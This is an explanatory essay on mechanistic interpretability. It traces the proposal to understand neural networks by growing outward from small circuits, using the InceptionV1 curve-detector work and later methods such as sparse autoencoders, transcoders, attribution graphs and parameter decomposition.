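# Building up understanding of a neural network piece by piece

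## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Neural networks recognise objects in photographs, translate text and write software, but nobody has a description of how they do it. Their developers design the training procedure, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that this procedure determines how a network learns, not what it learns.

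Explanations of this kind have mostly failed for whole networks but have worked for some small parts. In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) proposed starting from such parts and extending the understanding outward. Chris Olah led the interpretability team at OpenAI before leaving to help start Anthropic, another AI company, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from his groups.

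### What is inside a trained network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah notes that training changes the weights but usually not the pattern of connections. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations vary from one input to the next.

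A real case makes this easier to picture. InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in one of its middle layers that responds to cars. It draws on neurons in earlier layers that respond to windows and to wheels. A toy version with only two inputs looks like this:

car = ReLU(1 × window + 1 × wheel − 1)

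ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The two 1s are weights and the −1 is a constant, all set by training. Suppose the window and wheel activations always lie between 0 and 1. A photograph of a car might give 0.9 for windows and 0.8 for wheels, so the car neuron puts out 0.7. A house might give 0.9 for windows and 0 for wheels, so the sum is −0.1 and the neuron puts out zero. It also puts out zero for a bicycle, which has wheels but no windows.

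The real neuron has many more inputs, and its response depends on where they appear in the image. In this type of image network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so windows count as evidence of a car when they appear at the top, and wheels when they appear at the bottom.

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a different architecture, the transformer. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each position in a text and updates those lists layer by layer, using two main kinds of component. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. For each position, it computes how much to draw on each earlier position, then copies over a mixture in those proportions. The head computes the proportions anew for each text using fixed weights, so the proportions are not themselves weights in the sense above.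 An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer consists of neurons much like the car neuron and processes each position separately. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing and combining information across the text, and MLP layers as often transforming it or retrieving stored facts.

Both kinds of component add their output to a running total, the residual stream. If one leaves aside a rescaling step, then at any depth

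total = input + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLP layers so far.

Each component's contribution is a separate term in a sum, which makes it convenient to study a network in parts. The components still depend on one another, because each computes its output from the total of the earlier terms. Removing one term therefore changes the later ones as well.

### Features and circuits

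A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a wheel. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. Often a combination of neurons does, and many neurons respond to several unrelated features, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

The definition of a feature is not settled. Olah admitted in the talk that he had no compelling one. Defining a feature as "a property that humans can understand" would exclude anything a network might represent that people have no concept for, and he did not want the definition to refer to humans at all. He wanted the term to mean a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he could not say precisely what that is. Barez and colleagues use a working definition that ties a feature to a concept. The feature's activation must predict the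 concept and causally affect how the model expresses it.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The toy car detector is a circuit with three features and two weights. Olah and colleagues often worked with circuits of fewer than a dozen features, though they allow for much larger ones. In later research on transformers, the parts of a circuit can also be entire attention heads or MLP layers.

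### The proposal

Olah grants that understanding an entire network is very hard. But researchers may be able to understand portions of it, and might then "rigorously grow out from understanding tiny little portions to understanding larger chunks". The word "rigorously" is important because the account of the larger chunks is supposed to be as reliable as the account of the small portions.

Olah proposed this in response to a habit he had noticed in discussions of interpretability, where people treat the problem as either something that should be easy or something impossible. He guessed that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. That would be very demanding, but people sometimes succeed at very demanding work, and nobody concludes from the difficulty of biology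 that cells are beyond understanding. This argument only answers the objection that the task is impossible. It doesn't show that anyone will succeed, so the positive case has to come from what the small portions of a network are like.

Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network to compiled software. A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which in practice they cannot. Training produces something like the binary directly, without any source code. The network's parameters (its weights and trained constants) correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the contents of memory, and its neurons or features to variables.

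Comparing a neural network to a computer program explains why reading the network's parameters might succeed where testing cannot. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten dots has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30, and a real photograph has vastly more. No one can learn what a function does across so many inputs by trying them. Olah argues that considering only realistic inputs helps less than it seems to, because almost any object could enter a natural photograph from any side. Yet programmers routinely understand programs with enormous input spaces by reading the code, which, like a network's parameters, is a finite description of what happens on every input.

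Weights can be understood only by someone who knows what they connect. The equation y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and so is a weight of 1 between two unidentified neurons. This is why, as Olah remarks in the 80,000 Hours interview, researchers have often examined the weights in the first layer of an image network but hardly ever those in later layers. First-layer weights connect to the red, green and blue values of the picture, whose meaning everyone knows. In later layers, the features have to be identified before the weights can be understood. Once they have been, in Olah's view, little translation remains. Answering a question after the talk, Olah said that the weights are the code, and that there is no simpler explanation of the car detector than that it responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

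### Why start with the smallest parts

People mostly want answers to large questions about a model, such as whether it will lie to them. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) concedes that beginning with individual neurons looks like a strange way to find out. He avoids starting with the large questions because doing so makes it too easy to find what one is looking for.

Top-down searches usually use linear probes. Researchers record a layer's activations on many inputs and train a small classifier to predict some property from them. If the classifier does well, the layer contains information about the property. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reliably contain dog-head detectors. But the layers just before the detector contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A probe on one of those earlier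 layers will succeed, and the researcher will report a dog detector in a layer that is better described as containing only the features used to build one.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, which is also the first step of what a neuron in the next layer does. A researcher who trains a probe to detect dogs has in effect built the next layer's dog neuron and mistakenly attributed it to the layer before. Barez and colleagues distinguish more generally between a property that someone can compute from a layer and one that the layer encodes. They add that a layer may carry information that later layers never use.

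One standard check on a probe is to train it again on randomly assigned labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches there, which exposes probes flexible enough to fit anything. This would not help with the dog example, because snouts and fur really are associated with dogs. Intervening on the network is a stronger test, and researchers now often use it to back up a probe. But deleting the probe's weighted sum from the earlier layer would presumably damage dog recognition even if that layer had no dog detector, because the later detector relies on the same features. To tell a dog detector from a collection of dog parts, one has to look at what the individual features are and how the weights combine them. The distinction matters a great deal for explaining how the network works, though not for someone who only wants to detect dogs reliably.

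Claims about small circuits are easier to check. Olah and colleagues argue that these claims are falsifiable, since a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits its weights, and that for small enough circuits such claims become questions of mathematical reasoning. For example, we can prove that the toy car detector never responds to windows alone, without testing it on any photographs. If the wheel activation is 0, the sum is at most 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the ReLU outputs zero. We can also use the formula to predict that changing the constant from −1 to 0 will make houses start to set the detector off.

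The proof assumes that the number called "window" tracks windows. Olah raised this problem in the talk and proposed explaining the window detector from its own inputs, then those inputs from theirs, if necessary all the way back to the image. He called this a lot of work, but the process does end once it reaches the pixels.

The whole proposal depends on Olah and colleagues' suggestion that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Circuits could then serve as an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability, as axioms do for mathematics. Mathematicians seldom work directly from axioms, and programmers seldom think in processor instructions, but both can fall back on that level to settle whether a claim is true. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah expects most of the interesting work to involve larger structures, which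 relate to circuits roughly as organs relate to small blood vessels. The foundation is meant to let researchers trust their claims about these structures.

The two parts of this argument are not equally well supported. People can demonstrate, one circuit at a time, that claims about small circuits can be checked. The idea that large claims reduce to small ones is a conjecture, and Olah describes the ideas in the essay as extremely speculative. A reduction trivially exists, because a network's parameters and inputs determine everything it does. But the proposal needs a reduction that is short enough for someone to carry out and is stated in terms that connect with the original question. A claim such as "This model never manipulates people" has no ready translation into features and weights, and there is no guarantee that a manageable one exists.

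### What the proposal needs

Understanding can grow in the way Olah describes only if people can check the individual pieces, the checks still hold when researchers join the pieces, the number of distinct pieces is manageable, and whatever is left over can be measured. Olah does not list these requirements himself, but each follows from something in his argument.

A piece is checkable if someone can make a definite claim about it that could turn out to be false. The toy car detector qualifies because its inputs and its output each stand for one thing. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can't be described so simply, and a weight between two such neurons is even harder to interpret.

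Explanations of separate pieces are difficult to join because explanations of real circuits are approximate. Suppose a computation has ten steps in sequence, the explanation of each step is right on 95% of inputs, and the errors are independent. All ten explanations are then right together on only about 60% of inputs. Real errors may cancel out or may accumulate faster than this, and checking the pieces separately does not show which.

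Whether a large network can feasibly be understood piece by piece depends on how many different pieces it has. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A model with 200 billion parameters would divide into four million pieces of that size. The job might still be feasible if most of them were variations on a few patterns.

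Finally, some of the network nearly always remains unexplained. Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1 in unusual depth, but they still mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. These weights may be noise, or they may have a meaningful effect together. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an analysis can identify a genuine pathway to some behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. How serious this is depends on what one wants to conclude. Olah's most ambitious hope is to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain harmful thing in any situation, because it contains no feature that would take part in doing it. He does not think the field is anywhere near this. Such a claim is only as reliable as the search for those features, and a feature that rarely becomes active could easily sit in the unexplained part. Researchers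 who want to make the claim therefore need to know how large that part is.

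## Growing outward from one circuit in an image model

In 2020 and 2021, Olah's team at OpenAI and some outside collaborators made the fullest early attempt to grow an understanding of a network outward from a small circuit. They set out to explain every neuron in InceptionV1, along with its connections. The online journal Distill published the work as a series called the Circuits thread. It considered the network's roughly 10,000 distinct neurons a lot, but still feasible for a group. Although InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and most of the field has since moved on to language models, the project remains a useful case because the team started close enough to the pixels to trace every connection back to the image.

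### Seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves

The team most closely studied ten "curve detectors", neurons in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b (3b for short). Each responds most strongly to a curved line or edge with a radius of around 60 pixels, at a different orientation from the others. The network applies the same neurons at every position in the image, so ten are enough to detect curves anywhere in it.

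Nobody trained InceptionV1 to find curves, and many researchers at the time doubted that neurons inside an image classifier tracked anything as well defined as a curve. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, therefore split the claim that some of its neurons detect curves into four parts: the neurons are activated by curves themselves, not by something that tends to accompany them; they respond to many kinds of curve; they have no other meaningful function; and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments in *Zoom In*, but none supports all four parts by itself.

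One argument uses feature visualisation, in which a computer starts from a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. For these neurons the result is always a curve, even when the researchers reward the procedure for producing varied images. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so this is good evidence that curves cause the neurons to activate. But the method only shows what activates a neuron most, so it could miss a second, weaker trigger.

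Finding weaker triggers requires looking at ordinary photographs. Cammarata and colleagues did this in most detail for a single neuron, 3b:379, which is active in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images with no curve. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, but strong activations are very rare. When the neuron is active, it is usually barely active, and most of the curves in the dataset also seemed to activate it weakly or not at all.

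The team responded by weighting each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, so that one activation of 10 counts as much as ten activations of 1. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. When they visualised the earlier neurons that had contributed to the activation, they found faint curves in many images labelled as having none. This evidence may add little, because the earlier neurons include line and curve detectors, so the visualisation would show curves even if those detectors had misfired.

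Photographs also can't fully separate curves from the objects that contain them. Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks, so the team drew artificial curves and varied their radius, orientation, colour and filling. These simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Activation rose as the researchers gradually rounded a sharp angle into an arc. The drawings are the best evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general, though no set of drawings covers every possible shape. However, barely perceptible changes in a curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The neuron typically behaves as a curve detector, but it would be unwise to rely on that description for an image designed to fool the network.

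Another test rotates photographs that activate one detector. As the first detector's activation fades, the detector for the next orientation becomes active. This supports the claim that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is a curve, since detectors for oriented fur would presumably pass the same test.

Cammarata and colleagues also noticed two large gaps in the range of orientations the ten neurons covered, partly filled by neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later examined combinations of neurons in the same layer and found curve features that fill several of the gaps. The original team described the ten neurons well but missed these other features because they examined neurons one at a time.

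These four arguments all consider only the image the neuron responds to and the number it outputs. The other three concern its connections. Researchers can work out a method for detecting curves from the neuron's incoming weights, check that the neurons it feeds would find curves useful, and set weights by hand using the method to see whether it works. Of the seven arguments, only reading the incoming weights could in principle reveal every cause of the neuron's activity. In practice, it can't because there are many small weights that nobody understands, and the reading also depends on how accurately the earlier neurons are labeled.

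Olah and colleagues concluded that curves activate these neurons, that each neuron prefers a different orientation, and that any other triggers are rare or weak. This seems right, though weak activations are common enough to add up, as the 55% figure suggests.

### Backward to the pixels

The curve detectors are a good starting point because only four layers separate them from the image. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes those layers.

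The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle with a particular side dark. Neurons in the second layer combine Gabor filters that are negatives of each other, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond to longer lines, and others respond to tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains early curve detectors. The full curve detectors in the next layer, mixed3b, get most of their input from these and from line detectors.

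A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one. When both detect curves of the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore activates when small, correctly oriented pieces of curve lie along the path of a larger one. When the early detector responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along that path are negative. Early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, but full detectors do not, presumably because of these negative weights.

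The weights rotate along with the features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show this for four curve detectors at right angles to one another. If *a* is the orientation of an early detector, *b* the orientation of a full one and *θ* the angle of a turn, then approximately

weights from (*a* + *θ*) to (*b* + *θ*) = weights from *a* to *b*, with the grid turned by *θ*.

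This makes the explanation easy to test. Someone who has worked out how the network detects an arch (the top of a circle) can predict the weights for a bowl (the bottom of a circle) before looking at them. The grid of weights should be the same, but flipped upside down. If it isn't, either the explanation of the arch detector is wrong or the two neurons are less alike than they appear.

The real weights are less neat than the rule. Olah and colleagues chose those four detectors because their weights were clean and evenly spaced, and they warn that a member of such a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception. The grids are also a simplification. The signal passes through a narrow intermediate step between the two layers, and the researchers multiply the weights before and after this step to get a single grid, which leaves out a ReLU. Reading these grids therefore gives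 an approximate answer, whereas reading the toy car detector's weights gave an exact one for every input.

### Forward to circles, spirals and cups

The 3b curve detectors feed the next layer, mixed4a (4a), which has detectors for large circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. A circle detector has positive weights from arch detectors in the upper part of its grid, from bowl detectors in the lower part, and from the other orientations at the matching positions around the edge. The network also has a detector with these positions swapped, so that every curve bends away from the centre. It detects a pinched, star-like shape that the team calls an evolute.

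The same arrangement recurs at different sizes. Tiny curve detectors in the third layer feed a small circle detector in the fourth, early curve detectors in the fourth feed a medium-sized evolute detector in the fifth, and the full curve detectors feed large circle and evolute detectors in 4a. A researcher who understands the small circle detector therefore knows what to look for in the large one.

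Suppose someone has established what the 3b curve detectors do and wants to identify an unknown neuron in 4a. If the weights show that arches above and bowls below excite the neuron, and the other curves fit the same pattern, it should respond to circles. Feature visualisation and photographs that activate the neuron provide a separate answer, because neither requires interpreting the weights. If the photographs showed fur, there would have to be a mistake somewhere, perhaps in the label on one of the curve detectors. If they show wheels and plates, they support both the new label and the curve detector labels, since curves are a sensible thing to build circles from.

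This reasoning could become circular. Someone who identifies the curve detectors by the circle detectors they feed, and the circle detectors by the curve detectors that feed them, could be wrong about both. A chain of explanations going back to the pixels prevents this, and that chain gets longer with every layer.

The labels also become harder to assign almost immediately. Neuron 406 in 4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Photographs helped explain why by showing that the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues consider it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. It is encouraging that a second kind of evidence corrected a misleading first impression. But the researchers also use the neuron as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, since at this depth somebody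 has to decide whether a neuron represents an abstract shape or an object in the world.

Some circuits much further from the pixels were still readable. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a four-layer circuit that recognises dog heads, with separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and both feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. A simpler circuit could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The team also tested this kind of explanation by intervening on the network. Olah (2020) reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks led the network to misclassify animals facing right, as expected if the explanation is correct.

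### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The last of the seven arguments is the most demanding. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned about the curve detectors to build artificial ones. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in the artificial curve detectors. This is the circuit of about 50,000 parameters that he mentioned in the 80,000 Hours interview. He kept the architecture of InceptionV1 but avoided looking at the trained network while writing the first version, so that any resemblance would not come from copying.

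The team tested the artificial and natural detectors on the same drawn curves, and their activations roughly matched across a range of radii and orientations. In a preliminary experiment on the whole network, setting the natural curve detectors to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the artificial ones recovered half of that loss.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a 2021 forum post responding to a request for research proposals from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, agrees with the goal of the curve experiment, which was to replace a piece of a network without making the network worse. The post argues that this is exactly the right goal, and that achieving it would be stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks. But it argues that the experiment didn't achieve it, because the sample was so small that the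 true effect could be quite different from the measured one, though probably not zero.

The other objection is that recovering half of the loss may be less impressive than it sounds. The later layers were trained with curve detectors whose activations vary in a certain way. Setting all those activations to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they encountered in training, which might do far more damage than losing the information about curves would. If so, a replacement that captured only some crude statistics of the original might also recover half of the loss. For example, if holding each detector at its average activation would have recovered 40%, the hand-written algorithm would account for only the other 10 percentage points. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the recovery came from detecting curves.

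The replacement tests whether the team correctly described what the neurons contribute to the network. A different method of detecting curves would restore the network's performance just as well if it were equally accurate, so even a complete recovery would not show that the network detects curves in the way the team describes. Checking that requires comparing the weights.

Much of the shortfall probably had mundane causes. For example, the artificial circuit worked in greyscale, while the original uses colour. The forum post recommends "finishing the job" on curve detectors as a project for newcomers. To make this easier, it suggests replacing a single detector with any efficient program, which need not fit the network's architecture. It also recommends studying the cases where the copy and the original disagree. Its author also worried that curve detectors may be among the easiest circuits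 in the network, in which case even success with them would not tell us much about a neuron picked at random.

### How far the catalogue reached

Meanwhile, the team tried to cover the early layers broadly. The overview of early vision sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into groups by what they seem to respond to, from edges and colour contrasts to object boundaries, eyes and very small heads. Olah and colleagues suspect that some of these groups are real, but say that many are categories of convenience or ones they have little confidence in.

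The individual entries are just as uneven. The team gave a few neurons the full treatment described above but spent only a few minutes on many others. This is understandable, since the ten curve detectors took months when the team had expected a week. Cammarata and colleagues argue that this is less discouraging than it seems, because a glance at the visualisations and photographs is usually enough to identify a neuron's main function. That may be true, but a catalogue made largely from such glances is a weaker foundation for studying the next layer than the curve detectors are.

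In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage of early vision. If early vision means the same 1,056 neurons, about 850 of the 3,000 were in the first five layers. The other 2,150 were among the roughly 9,000 later neurons, so the team understood only about a quarter of those. Even so, Olah said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network, and he proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try to understand completely.

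That did not happen, and several of the difficulties were already visible in the fifth layer, 3b. Some neurons there can no longer be described simply in terms of lines and textures but do not yet correspond to a particular object. They seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part, but they also respond to many other things. Rotated copies become less common in the middle of the network, though mirror-image pairs remain, so understanding one neuron helps explain fewer of the others. Artificial test images also become harder to make. A curve is easy to draw, but testing a dog-head detector in the same way requires a three-dimensional model of a dog.

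According to both *Zoom In* and Gorton's later account, the main obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The car detector from the previous section is a clean neuron with a readable circuit behind it, but it can't be followed forward as the team followed the curves into circles, because the next layer has no clean car detector for it to feed. Instead, the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Someone explaining the network one neuron at a time can't get past this point, even if they understand the car detector perfectly.

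## Which units the pieces are made of

Polysemantic neurons stopped the work on InceptionV1 because nobody could interpret the weights between them. The best-known example, neuron 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, too many to consider individually. The weight may be useful for only one of these relations, while other weights cancel its effect on the rest.

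The problem gets worse as a circuit grows. A chain of four such neurons has 625 possible readings. The account of the curve detectors became easier to trust when the team traced their connections to circle detectors, but an account made of polysemantic neurons becomes vaguer with each neuron added. Extending a circuit therefore depends on finding units that each have one describable meaning and whose connections people can read. For several years most researchers looked for units other than neurons. In 2026 several groups argued that this had been unnecessary, at least in recent models.

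### Five features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer of a thousand neurons has only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. If a network represents each feature with one of these directions, every feature involves many neurons, so every neuron takes part in many features. The network can store more features this way, though they interfere with one another a little.

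Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to do this. They trained networks to compress a list of features, *x*, into a shorter list of numbers, *h*, and then to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

With five features and two numbers, *W* is five arrows in a plane. The network stores a feature by adding its arrow to *h*, and reads it back by measuring how far *h* points along that arrow. The constants *b* let it subtract a fixed amount from each reading. Training penalises the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with a heavier penalty for features the researchers marked as important.

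When the features are present most of the time, the network keeps only the two most important ones, with their arrows at right angles. When each feature is rare enough, it keeps all five and spaces their arrows evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

A short calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose each arrow has length one and only feature A is present, with a strength of 1. The reading for A is 1. The two neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees away, so they read cos 72° = 0.31, and the two far arrows read cos 144° = −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. Only A is left, at 0.69, and longer arrows can bring it back to 1.

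Now suppose A and C are both present, where C is one of the far arrows. A and C each read 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature B, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The output therefore omits both features that were present and includes an absent one. If each feature occurs independently 1% of the time, only about 4% of a given feature's appearances include another feature, so such mistakes add little to the average error. The share rises to 94% if each feature occurs half the time.

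Each of the two stored numbers responds to several of the five features, as a polysemantic neuron does. The clean units still exist, but they are directions that researchers have to find. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far this result applies to real networks. They chose rare features and a network with fewer stored numbers than features, and the experiment doesn't show whether large models meet those conditions.

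### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, the next task is to recover them from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes in the activations *a* at one place in the model and puts out a much longer list of feature activations *f*, from which it must then rebuild *a*:

*f* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

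‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets how much. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use any directions that span the space. The penalty favors describing each input with a few features, which is only possible if the directions in *D* match things that occur separately. An autoencoder with five features, applied to many values of *h* from the toy network, should find the five corners of the pentagon. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it.

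The weak point is the assumption that the sparsest description is also the one the network uses. Suppose a language model represents both "begins with S" and "snake". On the word "snake", the autoencoder could activate one feature for each. But the penalty is lower if the snake feature's direction already includes "begins with S", so that the "begins with S" feature can stay at zero. That feature then responds to almost every word beginning with S except "snake", which researchers call absorption. Studying only the words that activate the feature would not reveal the exception.

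In a related problem, called splitting, one feature breaks up into several narrower ones when someone trains a longer list. A layer therefore has no definite number of features. This is awkward for a proposal that depends on counting and joining pieces, because two teams with different list lengths will draw different circuits for the same behaviour.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, cite both faults as reasons to doubt learned features. They also object that the part of the activations the autoencoder fails to rebuild has no interpretation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one autoencoder, which leaves this part out, usually reduces a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

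Even a perfect sparse autoencoder would only describe what a layer contains. To explain how features in one layer produce features in a later one, a researcher also has to account for the neurons of the MLP layer in between. The effect of one feature on the next can depend on which other features are affecting the same neurons at the time, so no single weight describes it.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

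A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP layer itself. As nuppal (2026) explains in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, it usually takes the activations that go into an MLP layer and learns to reproduce what comes out, again through a long list of sparse features. Each feature reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another. If no other component intervenes, the weight from feature A in one layer to feature B in a later one is simply

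(direction A writes) · (direction B reads),

a single number that doesn't depend on the input. This seems to restore the situation in the early layers of InceptionV1, where researchers could read a curve detector off its weights.

In practice, many of these numbers are misleading. The residual stream holds many more features than it has dimensions, so many features' directions overlap slightly by accident, even when the features never occur together. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore mostly studies the connections that matter on one prompt at a time.

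The researchers used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. For a given prompt, they computed an attribution graph whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidate next words. An arrow from one feature to another shows the size of its direct effect, which is the first feature's activation multiplied by its weight to the second. These effects can pass through attention heads, but the method holds each head's attention pattern fixed for that prompt. The researchers then pruned the graph to its most influential nodes and grouped similar features by hand.

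*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". It had worked out the state as an intermediate step without writing it down. But the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

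Some of what is missing goes into error nodes, one for each layer and position. Each holds the difference between the MLP layer's real output on that prompt and the transcoder's imitation, so that the contributions in the graph sum to the real output. But an error node has arrows leading out of it and none leading in, so tracing an answer back to one shows how much of the answer came from there but not why. The graphs also cannot explain behaviour that depends mainly on which positions an attention head attends to, because the method takes that as given. In small models such as GPT-2, nuppal has tried to fill this gap by training further transcoders to imitate how heads compute those positions.

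Attribution graphs therefore build up understanding differently from the curve circuit, which explains the curve detector on any image. Each graph covers only one prompt, so someone who has understood a hundred graphs still has to show that they are parts of the same mechanism.

### Pieces of the weights

The methods so far all divide up activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the network's weights as a sum

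*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

and train the pieces to satisfy several conditions at once. They must add up to the original weights. On any one input, as few of them as possible should be necessary. Each piece should also be simple, in the sense that it reads and writes few directions. What goes in is the trained network with a set of inputs, and what comes out is a list of candidate mechanisms, most of which someone could delete on a given input without changing the answer.

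*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made this more practical. Each piece reads exactly one direction and writes one direction. For every input, an auxiliary network estimates how much each piece matters. Training shrinks the pieces rated unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the output, so a piece whose importance the auxiliary network underestimates will soon cause an error.

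This approach appeals to anyone who wants to build up from checked parts. Its pieces are made of the network's own weights and should together account for almost all of them, whereas a transcoder is a substitute for part of the network. However, the early evidence comes from very small networks, including toy models of superposition in which the researchers already knew the right answer. The pieces also need labels, like any other unit, and a piece can be shown to be unimportant only on the inputs someone has tried.

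Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since used a method of this kind, called VPD, on a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If MLP layers carried out many more computations than they have neurons, we would expect VPD to find more pieces than neurons. This is weak evidence, because the method's pressure toward few pieces could merge separate mechanisms or miss rare ones. But it agrees with a series of results from 2026 that started from the neurons themselves.

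### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model has to continue a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They ranked the units of each kind by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the top units, fixed all the others at their average activation, and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 sentence pairs they had not used for the ranking. They also removed the top units to see whether the preference disappeared.

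About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Circuits made of autoencoder features are about the same size. Earlier comparisons probably understated how well neurons work, for two reasons. They usually measured the output of the MLP layer, which mixes the neurons' activations together, and circuits built from those outputs were around a hundred times larger. They also estimated each unit's effect with a noisier method.

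These circuits are small but less complete than the curve circuit. The attention heads stayed in place throughout, so the 200 neurons account for only the MLP layers' part of the computation. A person can read the labels of 200 neurons, but the circuits have too many connections to read one by one. When Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead, they needed around 100,000 connections to retain over 80% of the preference.

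The team also repeated the Dallas example. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model. Scaling the activations in a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, usually as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. A single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

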